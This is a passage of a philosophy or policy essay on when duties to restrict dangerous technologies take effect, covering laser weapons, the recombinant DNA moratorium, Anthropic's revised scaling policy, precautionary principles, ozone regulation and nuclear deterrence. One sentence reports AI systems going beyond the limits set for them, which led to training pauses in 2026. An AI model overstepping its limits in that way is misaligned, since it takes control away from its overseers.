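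Governments do argue this way. An official might say that since the government has decided to build the bomb, its only remaining duty is to build it safely. The Internet Encyclopedia replies that nobody can escape a duty just by intending to break it, so the duty not to build the bomb remains in force until the bomb exists. A plan to dismantle the bomb doesn't amount to permission to build it either. The Catholic Church's conditional acceptance of nuclear deterrence raised a similar worry.

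The encyclopedia also distinguishes between breaking a duty and having a pro tanto duty outweighed. In Chisholm's puzzle, the state broke the first duty even though nothing outweighed it. A government that dismantles a weapon has therefore made amends and cannot claim that it was right all along.

### Four possible triggers

The form of the duty leaves open what C should be. The most obvious choice is harm already done. Evidence of harm is hard to dismiss because there are victims, and people who doubted the danger can see that they were wrong. But waiting for that evidence sacrifices the first victims. This criterion also works badly when harm is slow and spread out, as with leaded petrol, and it could be useless against a technology whose first accident was also its worst.

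A second possible trigger is demonstrated capability, meaning that someone has shown the technology can do the harm. This allows people to act before anyone gets hurt, and a demonstration is easier to check than a forecast. But many useful things have destructive capabilities. Chlorine can kill many people, but waterworks use it to disinfect drinking water, and a strictly applied capability trigger would shut them down.

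A trigger based on estimated risk avoids this because it depends on how likely the harm is as well as how bad. A regulator might order repairs to any dam with more than a one-in-ten-thousand chance each year of drowning people downstream. This works because engineers have records of many dams. A new technology may have no such records, and two honest experts' estimates can differ a thousandfold, so whether the trigger goes off depends on which expert is chosen.

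Loss of control means that the people responsible can no longer direct the technology, recall it or switch it off. It is a good trigger for a duty to restrict because it can be identified without guessing anyone's motives and is a sign that the chance to restrict may be slipping away. Its weakness is that it comes late. When an oil well blew out under the Deepwater Horizon rig in 2010, it took 87 days to stop the flow. The US government halted other deepwater drilling for several months, which may have prevented a second blowout but came too late for the first. AI companies' pauses in training during 2026 also followed incidents in which their systems had gone beyond the limits set for them.

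### Blinding lasers and recombinant DNA

The 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons is a good test case because states adopted it before armies had used such weapons widely. A Chinese company was already offering a portable blinding laser for export, and the US Army had developed a rifle-mounted laser, which it cancelled that October. The duty to restrict had therefore begun under a capability trigger, but not yet under a harm trigger. Nobody needed an elaborate risk estimate, because doctors already knew how a strong laser damages the eye.

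A ban triggered by capability alone would have gone too far, though, since it would also have covered rangefinders, which no major army would have given up. States instead limited the ban to lasers designed to blind, which made purpose part of the test. Even for these weapons, the protocol forbids use and transfer but not production or possession. It sets no condition for ending the ban, which seems right, since an army's reasons for not permanently blinding people will not expire.

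The moratorium on recombinant DNA included a condition for ending it from the start. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. The biochemist Paul Berg had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but he postponed the experiment after colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread. In July 1974 he and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would put genes from animal viruses into bacteria.

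The letter called for the pause to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or developed adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The second condition mattered more. When about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975, they still did not know how dangerous the experiments were, but they agreed on precautions, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, with stricter precautions for riskier work. Most research resumed under those conditions after a pause of about seven months, while the most dangerous experiments stayed off limits.

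Nobody had fallen ill from the new molecules, so the restrictions were not a response to harm. Scientists had shown that they could join and copy the DNA, but they had not shown that the result was dangerous, and they had no reliable estimate of the risk. They acted largely because they might lose control of something that could reproduce. A rule that required restriction only above a certain estimated risk might never have taken effect, because nobody could have made the estimate. The research has caused no known epidemic in the decades since, which suggests either that the precautions worked or that the danger was small all along.

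The weak point was that the people at Asilomar decided whether the exit condition had been met, and most of them either did this research or wanted to. The residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, had no say. In 1976 their city council imposed its own moratorium on the riskier experiments while a panel of citizens reviewed them. The panel let the work go ahead with some extra precautions. In this case the outsiders reached much the same conclusion as the scientists, but residents had more reason to trust a panel that had nothing to gain from the experiments.

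### Whether societies act in time

Some people think arguing over early triggers is wasted effort, because societies respond only to the late one. In *When is it wrong to use artificial intelligence?*, the newspaper columnist Ross Douthat (2026) argues that people react against a technology only once its harms are undeniable. He points out that factory laws answered existing abuses, that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons would have looked very different without Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that nobody in 2010 could have stirred up the present backlash against children's smartphones. In 1955, von Neumann made much the same prediction about bans on technology.

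Both cases above count against this as a universal rule, but they are poor models for a large industry. The lasers had few buyers, and in 1974 recombinant DNA research was done by a fairly small group of academics who had not yet made any money from it. Douthat's other reason for thinking that mass resistance to AI would fail is that it comes too late, since the technology has already created so much wealth and involved so many institutions. The control dilemma is that a technology is easiest to restrict before anyone knows its harms and hardest to restrict once they are plain.

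People may still have a duty before the harm occurs, even if Douthat is right about how they behave, because people are often slow to do what they ought to do. Douthat himself advises critics to support modest regulation now and to say which particular uses are wrong, so that the ideas are ready when the public is. That amounts to agreeing on R and A before C arrives, which is also the idea behind the promises AI companies have made.

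### AI developers' conditional promises

Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, have published promises about what they will do if their models become dangerous. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first of these safety frameworks in September 2023. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones.

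Anthropic (2026) describes its original Responsible Scaling Policy as a set of "if-then" commitments. If a model passed a capability threshold, such as enough biological knowledge to help someone make a dangerous weapon, the company would add stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. If the safeguards weren't ready, it would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. As with the DNA moratorium, the company could end a pause by putting better safeguards in place.

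The policy led Anthropic to build filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and to switch on its third level of safeguards in May 2025. But it was hard to tell whether a model was dangerous enough to require those safeguards. Anthropic's models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic says that it added the safeguards anyway in doubtful cases.

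Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 24 February 2026, dropped the general promise to pause. It separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to keep its existing safeguards, but it promises to delay a model only in certain situations, and only if the model is "highly capable", such as one that could fit two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into a single year.

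| Situation | What Anthropic promises | What ends the delay |
|---|---|---|
| It has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Having that argument, or no longer believing that it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of that kind | To delay until it matches or exceeds their reduction of risk | Matching them |
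| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | It does not promise to delay |

The promises do not cover a close race against a careless competitor, even though that situation led the company to rewrite the policy. In such a race, the company could release a model it considered seriously risky, as long as it published a report explaining why. If the explanation relied heavily on the risks other companies' models already posed, the company's board and a separate trust that helps oversee the company would have to approve the report.

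Under the first row of the table, the duty to delay can also end because a competitor has caught up. This is unusual, since most exit conditions concern the danger itself, as when a dam's operator waits until the dam is repaired. A competitor catching up doesn't make the model any safer, and may mean that there are now two dangerous models.

The company's main reason is competition. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, those others would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic adds that the ambiguous tests weakened its public case for action, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that no company could meet some of the higher standards alone. It cites a RAND report which found that protection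 against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports a statement in which the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

These reasons support different changes. If tests cannot show whether a model has crossed the line, the obvious remedy is a better trigger or a rule that doubt counts as crossing it. Anthropic had already been following such a rule. Ambiguity alone does not justify giving up the pause. The argument for giving it up depends on competition, and on whether a rival's carelessness excuses one's own.

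The main objection is that a company that makes a conditional promise about its own product can decide that a model has not crossed the threshold, move the threshold, or rewrite the promise. Williams and Freund give some support to each of these worries. Anthropic's old policy gave it an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, since doing so could have forced a costly pause. Anthropic's defenders themselves offered this as a reason to change the policy. The next threshold for automated AI research used to be a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Version 3.0 replaced it with the more demanding two-years-in-one test. To rewrite the promise, the chief executive and another officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust.

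Ordinarily, if you promise to lend a friend your car, only your friend can release you from the promise. Anthropic in effect made its promise to the public, but then released itself from it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reports that many outsiders think the company broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises worthless.

In its defence, Anthropic says it had always reserved the right to change the policy. The 2023 version allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The second version widened this to cases where a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, accepts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that people easily got the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic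 was responsible for this.

The defence partly succeeds. Treaties also have withdrawal clauses, and people don't usually call them worthless for that reason. But a party must give notice before leaving the 1963 test ban, which gives the others time to object or prepare. Anthropic promises only to publish a new version of its policy by the day it takes effect.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later accepted it. They never thought a pause was likely, and they prefer an honest statement of what a company will do to a promise it won't keep. They also value the new reports, which cover some models that the company uses only internally. Their judgement seems right about candour but is less reassuring about safety, because a pause would have been a costly and therefore believable warning. Reporting high risk while defending a release will not have the same effect. Williams and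 Freund also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the reporting.

When a party would otherwise judge its own promise, the usual remedy is to have an outsider judge it instead. In South Africa, inspectors decided when a bomb part had been destroyed. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that readers could not properly assess it. Even then, the reviewers can only publish their opinion.

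*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stronger measure for AI research with military uses. Committees could block the transfer or deployment of a system that crossed a threshold fixed in advance, but not the research or its publication. People whom the technology might harm would have votes on the committees, developers could appeal, and committee members would have protection against retaliation. Universities and funders could write such vetoes into contracts without waiting for a treaty.

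The proposal deals with the right problem, but Sahoo and colleagues have little evidence that it would work for AI. In their simple mathematical model, responsibility weakens as it passes along a chain of decision-makers. With their default numbers, only about 13 per cent of it is enforceable in a chain of six people, compared with 100 per cent with a veto. But the 100 per cent is an assumption, so the model cannot show that a veto would hold under pressure. They acknowledge that hostile interests might capture a committee. Like Anthropic with its biology tests, a committee would also have difficulty telling whether an AI model had crossed the line, which would limit the usefulness of its power to stop the model.

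## How much evidence and how strict a measure

A committee that can't tell whether a technology meets the criteria for restriction could wait for better evidence, but waiting may make the technology harder to restrict. The British scholar David Collingridge described this control dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), warning that by the time the harms are plain, control has become "costly and slow". In 1910, for example, nobody knew that exhaust fumes would fill Los Angeles with smog. Chemists worked out the cause around 1950, but by then the city had grown up around the car.

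Collingridge was less pessimistic about control than von Neumann. He thought people should rely less on forecasts and choose technologies they could correct later. According to Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, his advice included keeping several options open, making systems tolerant of mistakes, and managing how entrenched a technology becomes. A country can give up one kind of power station more easily if it has many small ones of different kinds than if it has a few giant plants. Evidence too thin to justify a ban can therefore still justify refusing to depend on a technology, although keeping spare options usually costs money.

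The dilemma is also milder for some technologies than for others. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) traces it to assumptions about timing, knowledge and power, and questions all of them. The assumption about knowledge often fails because new machines tend to do harm in ways that are already understood. For example, a new engine gives off gases that chemists understand, so regulators needn't wait for people to be hurt before acting. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, most of the big successes in controlling environmental and safety risks since the 1970s involved familiar harms like these. According to the same article, regulation is harder when the way a technology does harm is new, when the harm depends on how people react to the technology, or when the technology is a broad capability that nobody can define well.

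Even successful regulation usually came late. Regulators cleaned up cars only after millions were on the road. This worked because smog clears once the fumes stop, but regulating after the first failure is no use if that failure is permanent.

### Weak and strong precaution

Precautionary principles allow or require people to act against a serious threat before anyone has proved the harm. The best-known weak version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). It covers threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage, and provides that governments may not put off cost-effective protection merely because they lack "full scientific certainty". A government may still decline to act for other reasons, such as the expense of a measure.

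Strong versions of the precautionary principle give people a reason to act. In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. They called for precautionary measures even where nobody had fully established cause and effect, and wanted whoever proposes an activity to bear the burden of proof. An even stricter version, quoted in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017), would require phasing out or significantly restricting any activity that could cause a catastrophe by a scientifically plausible mechanism.

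Suppose two studies suggest that a new pesticide kills bees and a third finds no effect. Under the Rio wording, a minister cannot refuse to act merely because scientists disagree, but can refuse because farmers have no other way to save their crops. Under the Wingspread wording, the manufacturer must show that the pesticide is safe enough.

A company that bears the burden of proof only has to meet a set standard, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. The article calls it a misconception that the company must prove its product perfectly safe, as some critics assume, which would stop nearly all innovation. Bearing the burden also gives the company a reason to test its product.

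How much evidence is enough depends on which mistake would be worse. A scientist who announces an effect that doesn't exist may mislead other researchers for years, so scientists guard mainly against false alarms. A regulator who misses a real poison may kill people, so regulators have more reason to guard against missed dangers. Toxicologists, for example, usually take a dose that seems acceptable in animals and divide it by 100 to set a limit for people. They leave this margin because they don't know how sensitive people are, not because they believe people are 100 times more sensitive than rats.

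If a restriction does harm of size C and would entirely prevent a harm of size H, on average it is worth having once the probability of H exceeds C/H. If H is a million deaths, the threshold is 1 in 10,000 for a restriction that causes 100 deaths and 1 in a million for one that causes a single death. The standard of proof therefore depends on both the harm and the restriction, and evidence too weak to justify a ban may easily justify a warning label or an inspection.

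### Heeding the worse forecast

The formula needs a probability, but experts may disagree widely about it when a technology is new. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas proposed that when forecasts of a technology's distant effects conflict, people should give more weight to the gloomy forecast than to the hopeful one. He called the wider method a "heuristic of fear" because imagining a loss helps people discover what they value.

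Jonas argued that nobody can predict the long-term effects of powerful technologies with certainty, so anyone who waits for proof will decide too late. He also thought the possible mistakes had become too large. Evolution works in small steps and can survive many failures, but modern technology advances in great leaps, and one failure might be irreparable. Finally, he argued that people may gamble with what is theirs, and perhaps with some of what belongs to others, but have no right to stake humanity's whole future on an improvement, because humanity can survive without the improvement and extinction is permanent.

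His rule can also correct a bias. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes an argument by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters about fisheries, where scientists rarely know exactly how many fish a fleet can safely catch. People who profit from fishing press for optimistic estimates, so officials set the catch limit too high. Giving extra weight to pessimistic estimates would lower the limit.

The philosophers John Harris and Søren Holm object that always discounting one side's evidence will give people false beliefs. The usual reply is that regulators can act as if a danger were real without believing that it is, as toxicologists do when they divide the dose found safe in animals by 100 to set a limit for humans. A more practical problem is that the rule rewards exaggeration, because whoever describes the worst disaster gets the most influence unless somebody checks that the disaster is realistic.

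In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the broader objection that restrictions carry risks too, so a principle that forbids risky steps also forbids the restriction, doing nothing, and everything in between. He thinks people miss this because they look at only some of the risks, usually the new or vivid ones.

Nuclear power is a good example, because a country that gives it up may burn more coal. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes roughly 35 early deaths and about 4,000 projected cancer deaths to the 1986 Chernobyl accident. Pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010. The article concludes that the United States could replace all its coal plants with Soviet reactors and crews, suffer three Chernobyls a year, and still save thousands of lives. The saving would be closer to 1,100 lives a year,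 since three such accidents would kill about 12,100 people. A government that restricted reactors out of caution and burned coal instead would still probably cause more deaths than it prevented.

Sunstein's objection is strong against a rule that counts every conceivable harm, but weak against the Rio wording, which asks only for cost-effective measures. The philosopher Daniel Steel proposes a way to repair the stronger versions. If a precautionary rule recommends against its own remedy, he argues, people should demand better evidence of harm until it no longer does. They should then choose the cheapest of the remaining measures.

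Steel also examined cases that critics cite as excessive precaution. He found that governments had often imposed no restriction or only a mild one, such as the US warning label on products containing the sweetener saccharin. Delaying restrictions did far more harm in cases such as asbestos. The European Environment Agency, which has collected many such histories, concludes that societies have limited ability to prevent disasters when powerful interests oppose action. This evidence favours more caution, though it may be lopsided, because people who died for lack of a drug that no company developed can't be counted the way asbestos victims can.

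Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, replied to critics of precaution by limiting when worst-case reasoning applies. In a 2006 article he began with maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general rule this is far too timid. Suppose one option pays either 7 or 6 and another pays either 15 or 5. Maximin picks the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Drawing on the political philosopher John Rawls, Gardiner therefore accepts maximin only under four conditions:

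1. Nobody can estimate the probabilities with any confidence.
2. The people deciding care little about gains beyond what the safest option guarantees.
3. The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. Those outcomes are realistic and not merely imaginable.

These conditions answer much of Sunstein's objection. A restriction that might itself cause a disaster doesn't guarantee an acceptable outcome, so maximin gives no reason to choose it. The conditions also rule out far-fetched disasters. But people who disagree about a technology will often disagree about what is realistic or unacceptable, and Gardiner admits that the argument over climate change is about these questions. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that precaution has no single form, and that a handful of practices from navigation match people's intuitions better than Gardiner's rule does.

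### The ozone layer

The best-known international agreement to act on incomplete evidence is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, foam and spray cans because the gases were cheap, stable and harmless to breathe. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs were so stable that they would drift intact into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields people from the rays that cause skin cancer.

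Four years later the United States banned most CFC spray cans, although nobody had observed any ozone loss that could be linked to the gases. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. No model had predicted the drop, and some researchers attributed it to winds or the solar cycle.

In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the protocol while that dispute was still open. They agreed to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. Research aircraft were flying through the Antarctic ozone hole that month, and the measurements that tied the loss to chlorine came out after the signing. As the evidence grew stronger, governments tightened the treaty, and rich countries stopped nearly all CFC production by 1996. Scientists now expect ozone over most of the world to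 return to its 1980 level around 2040.

The protocol dealt with Collingridge's dilemma by starting with a moderate measure and requiring governments to review it regularly. A full ban in 1987 might have lost too much support, and waiting for proof would have let more CFCs build up in the air, where they last for decades. The case also fits Gardiner's conditions quite well, because the feared outcome was grave, its mechanism was well understood, and few people cared much which propellant their hairspray used.

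The Montreal Protocol can't show that precaution works better than weighing costs and benefits, because both approaches supported restricting CFCs. American government economists estimated that the benefits, mainly fewer skin cancers, would far exceed the costs. The treaty also illustrates Sunstein's point that precautions can create new risks. Companies replaced CFCs partly with hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but trap a great deal of heat, and in 2016 governments had to amend the protocol to cut those too.

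### Necessity, then proportionality

Governments can usually respond to a dangerous technology in several ways, some stricter than others, and they need a way to choose among them. Courts have developed one for laws that limit people's rights. Courts in Germany, Canada and the European Union first ask whether the measure works at all, then apply two further tests in order.

The first is necessity, the requirement that no milder measure would achieve the same protection. Suppose a town wants to close a factory that leaks solvent into a river. If a filter would stop the leak just as completely, closing the factory fails the test, and the town can reject closure without weighing the lost jobs against the harm to fish.

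The second test is proportionality, which requires that a measure not do more harm than good. If no filter exists, closing the factory is necessary to stop the leak. Closing it might still be disproportionate, for example if the solvent is nearly harmless and the factory is the only source of an important medicine.

The order matters because a measure can do more good than harm and still be harsher than necessary. If the town began with proportionality, it might decide that clean water mattered more than the factory and never consider whether a filter would be enough.

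The second test gives different results for different uses of CFCs. Hairspray makers could switch to other propellants at little cost. Many people with asthma relied on inhalers that used CFCs, and for years manufacturers had no good replacement, so governments exempted inhalers until one was available. CFCs do the same damage to the ozone layer whether they come from hairspray or inhalers, but banning them would have harmed the patients much more than the hairspray makers.

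However, a defender of a ban can almost always argue that it passes the necessity test, because milder measures seldom give exactly the same protection. In those cases, the judgment has to rest mostly on proportionality.

### A worked example

Suppose a technology saves 100 lives a year but also has a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of killing a million people. That makes 200 expected deaths a year, so on average the technology kills 100 more people than it saves. A ban would eliminate both the benefit and the risk. A partial restriction that kept 80 per cent of the benefit and removed 90 per cent of the risk would leave 80 lives saved and 20 expected deaths a year, a net saving of 60 lives on average.

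Compared with doing nothing, the ban passes both tests. It prevents 200 expected deaths while giving up 100 lives, and no milder measure protects people as fully. But moving from the partial restriction to the ban prevents only 20 more expected deaths and gives up 80 more lives. Proportionality must therefore apply to each increase in strictness as well as to the whole measure.

Now suppose nobody knows the risk precisely, and it could be anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 a year. The table shows expected lives saved minus expected deaths each year.

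| Yearly risk of killing a million people | No restriction | Partial restriction | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | +90 | +79 | 0 |
| 1 in 5,000 | −100 | +60 | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | −900 | −20 | 0 |

Someone who plans for the worst estimate should choose the ban, since zero is better than minus 20. Someone stricter, who plans for the worst possible outcome, would choose the ban however small the risk, because a million people could die even under the partial restriction.

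Expected value gives a different answer unless the high estimate is very likely. If 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 are equally probable, the average risk is about 1 in 2,000, and the partial restriction saves about 30 lives a year. The ban is better only if the higher figure is at least 80 per cent likely. When the risk is known, the partial restriction is the best of the three options if that risk is between about 1 in 45,000 and 1 in 1,250.

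Some economists prefer minimax regret, a rule that compares each option with what would have been best in hindsight. If the risk turns out to be low, there will be 90 more deaths a year under the ban than with no restriction. If the risk turns out to be high, there will be 20 more deaths a year under the partial restriction than under the ban, and 900 more with no restriction. The partial restriction has the smallest maximum regret, so this rule selects it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a dispute over whether minimax regret is cautious enough to count as precaution, since it gives some weight to lost benefits.

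Gardiner's conditions don't support the ban here either. The second condition requires people to care little about the gains they give up, but they would care about losing 80 lives a year. If the technology only made lipstick slightly cheaper, the condition would hold, and the case for a ban would be strong.

A person might favour the ban because the probabilities are unclear, or because a million deaths in one disaster deserve extra weight even when the odds are known. Buchak (2023), in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, calls these attitudes ambiguity-aversion and risk-avoidance, and argues that risk-avoidance is the better foundation for precaution. If scientists established that the risk was exactly 1 in 5,000, somebody who disliked only the ambiguity would have no reason left to prefer the ban, but a risk-avoider might still prefer it.

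### Clancy's model of dangerous science

Clancy makes a much larger calculation of this kind for science as a whole, comparing the world as it is with one where all science stops for a year. Stopping would delay the usual benefits of research, but it would also delay what he calls the "time of perils", when small groups will be able to design deadly viruses. He leaves aside the risks of AI itself, partly because companies do most AI research outside the academic system he is studying.

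Clancy introduces the model with a parent who can postpone the time of perils by a year by pausing science. The delay spares the child one year of an added risk d of dying. If the child died, the grandchild would never be born, so the expected loss from that risk is 2d lifetimes of welfare. But the delay also deprives the grandchild of a year's scientific progress, which Clancy estimates is worth 0.125 per cent of a lifetime's welfare from higher income and 0.261 per cent from longer life. The parent should pause science if 2d is greater than the sum of those gains, which means an added risk above about 0.2 per cent a year.

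The full model adds several assumptions:

- Research takes 20 years to become technology and another 54 to reach the average person in the world, whereas an engineered virus would spread in weeks.
- A year without science would eventually cut one year's income growth from technological progress by a quarter, from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent.
- Science is responsible for about 56 per cent of the gains in life expectancy.
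- The time of perils begins around 2038.
- Each year there is a 2 per cent chance that the world changes so much that past trends stop being a useful guide. Clancy uses this to discount the future.

With a realistic forecast of how health will improve, the break-even risk falls to about 0.13 per cent a year. Clancy takes estimates of the actual risk from a forecasting tournament, drawing on up to 89 superforecasters, who are generalists with a good record on short-term questions, and 14 specialists in biological security. The two groups argued with each other and still disagreed widely.

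| | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Added yearly risk of dying in an engineered pandemic | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Good done by a dollar of science, compared with giving it to someone who earns $50,000 a year | 68 times as much | 48 times as much |
| Yearly risk that an engineered pandemic ends humanity | 1 in 625,000 | About 1 in 4,375 |
| How much the long-run future must be worth before stopping science is better, in years of the whole world's present welfare | About 19,000 | 95 |

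The first two rows leave out extinction. The specialists' figure is like adding a pandemic on the scale of Covid-19 in 2021 every two and a half years, but even that is well below the break-even point. On these numbers, stopping science would do more harm than good.

The risk of extinction could reverse the result. Extinction would prevent later generations from living, so how bad it would be depends on how much their lives are worth. If the specialists' estimate of the risk is right, someone who expects humanity to have more than about a century of life as good as today's should want science to slow down. With a simpler forecast of health, the threshold is nearly five centuries, and many people would also expect humanity to have more than that. With the superforecasters' estimate of the risk, the threshold is tens of thousands of years.

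Jonas's rule would settle the disagreement in favour of the specialists, because their forecast was more pessimistic. Clancy prefers the superforecasters. He points out that the forecasters who best predicted other people's answers tended to give lower odds of extinction. People who worried most about AI were also far more pessimistic about asteroids and volcanoes, which suggests they are pessimistic in general. An earlier group of experts predicted biological attacks for 2013 to 2022, and their middle estimates added up to 2.75 attacks, but only one apparently occurred. These are reasonable grounds for doubting the specialists, but none tests a forecast of human extinction, which nobody can check until it is too late.

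Two other possibilities would strengthen the case for science. Researchers may already have published the dangerous discoveries, in which case a pause would delay the benefits without preventing the danger. Faster science may also produce vaccines and other defences sooner, which would shorten the time of perils. Clancy gives the specialists a one in four chance of being right and each of these possibilities about even odds. Multiplying the odds gives roughly a 6 per cent chance that the specialists are right and neither possibility holds, in which case faster science isn't worth the risk of extinction.

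He does not take the calculation further because he distrusts models that go so far beyond experience. But 6 per cent is not small when the stakes are this high. With his odds, the realistic version of the model suggests, very roughly, that stopping science would be better if the long-run future were worth more than 2,000 years of present welfare. This estimate ignores any lives that faster science might save by preventing extinction, so the true threshold could be much higher. Still, someone who cares more about the distant future than he does could accept all his probabilities and reject his conclusion.

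Clancy recommends speeding up science in general while separately funding work that reduces the risks. His model averages over all research, so it can't justify any particular experiment. He makes an exception for fields where the danger is unusually clear, such as experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Restricting such experiments would give up very little of the benefit he calculates for science as a whole.

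### Rights, distribution and irreversibility

Sums like these treat lives as interchangeable. In the worked example, the partial restriction saves 80 people and can be expected to kill 20. The 20 might be patients who accepted the risk in exchange for treatment, or neighbours whom nobody asked. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson criticises cost-benefit analysis for ignoring this difference. Like the families downwind of nuclear tests, the neighbours may have a claim to warning, consent or compensation even if the total favours the technology.

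A total can also hide who gains and who loses. Clancy's assumptions imply that people in poor countries would face an engineered virus within weeks of its release but might wait decades for medicines made possible by the same research. The political philosopher Catriona McKinnon uses such inequalities to argue for precautions against climate catastrophe. Governments that take unnecessary precautions waste money they could have spent on something better, but if they fail to take necessary ones, the worst-off people of a later generation may barely survive. She thinks justice requires governments to avoid the second outcome even when nobody can say how likely it is.

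Irreversible choices need special treatment because people may learn something later. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that a reversible option has extra value when better information is coming. For example, a government that leaves a rainforest standing can still decide next year whether to cut it down, which it can't do once the trees are gone.

The worked example can show how much this is worth. Suppose that a one-year study will reveal whether the risk is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000, with both equally likely, and that once the technology is in use, the government can loosen the partial restriction but can never return to a ban. If it starts with the partial restriction, it saves about 30 lives on average in the first year. After the study it can expect to save 35 a year, because it will either lift the restriction and save 90 or keep it and lose 20. If it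 starts with a ban, it saves nobody in the first year but can expect to save 45 a year afterwards, because it will either release the technology and save 90 or keep the ban and save nobody. The temporary ban makes up for the 30 lives not saved in the first year in about three years, even though the partial restriction looked better when no new evidence was expected.

That result depends on the study being conclusive. If it isn't, the ban goes on causing about 30 deaths a year, and those deaths are irreversible too. Bans can also be hard to undo. When a country stops building reactors for a generation, the engineers who knew how to build them retire, and a later government can't restore the industry just by lifting the ban.

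## Catholic teaching from nuclear deterrence to artificial intelligence

In 1982 the Catholic Church tolerated nuclear deterrence, the prevention of an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation, on the condition that it was a step towards disarmament. By 2017 Pope Francis was condemning even the possession of nuclear weapons. Leo XIV has since applied parts of the same reasoning to AI.

### Tolerating deterrence

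In 1965 the Second Vatican Council, a meeting of the world's Catholic bishops, called the indiscriminate destruction of whole cities a crime against God and humanity. The Church had not yet taken a position on owning nuclear weapons, but this condemnation made deterrence hard to defend. Each side in the Cold War relied largely on threatening the other's cities, and if it is wrong to destroy a city, it seems wrong to stand ready to do it.

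In a message to a UN special session on disarmament in June 1982, John Paul II wrote that under the conditions of the time deterrence based on balance "may still be judged morally acceptable" as a step towards progressive disarmament, though not as an end in itself. He warned governments not to be satisfied with this minimum, which always carried a real danger of explosion. His judgement makes sense only if giving up the weapons at once would have been more dangerous than keeping them for a while.

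The message granted a permission rather than imposing a duty, but the permission likewise depended on a condition. The message did not set a deadline for progress on disarmament, define how to measure that progress, or appoint anyone to check it. A government could therefore claim the permission for decades, provided it kept negotiating.

The American bishops made the condition more precise in *The Challenge of Peace*, a pastoral letter they approved by 238 votes to nine in May 1983. They ruled out attacks on cities, even in reply to an attack on American ones. They could see no situation that would justify starting a nuclear war on any scale, and they doubted that a limited one would stay limited. They then gave deterrence a "strictly conditioned moral acceptance", with three conditions:

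- Its only purpose may be to stop others from using nuclear weapons, which rules out plans to fight a long nuclear war or win one.
- A country may have enough weapons to deter an attack, but may not seek superiority.
- Every new weapon or change of strategy must be judged by whether it makes disarmament more or less likely.

A government could clearly fail these tests, but even a precise test has little force if nobody is prepared to declare that a government has failed it. The bishops opposed missiles that could destroy the enemy's missiles in their silos but were themselves easy to destroy, because such missiles tempt both sides to fire first. They noted that several experts put the American MX and Pershing II missiles in this category. The United States deployed both anyway, and the bishops did not withdraw their acceptance of deterrence.

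The letter also showed the limits of the doctrine of double effect. The US government assured the bishops that it did not target Soviet civilians as such, but the bishops noted that the American war plan reportedly listed 60 military targets inside Moscow. Bombing all of them would have killed much of the city's population, and the bishops thought that the number of deaths could be disproportionate even if every one was an unintended side effect.

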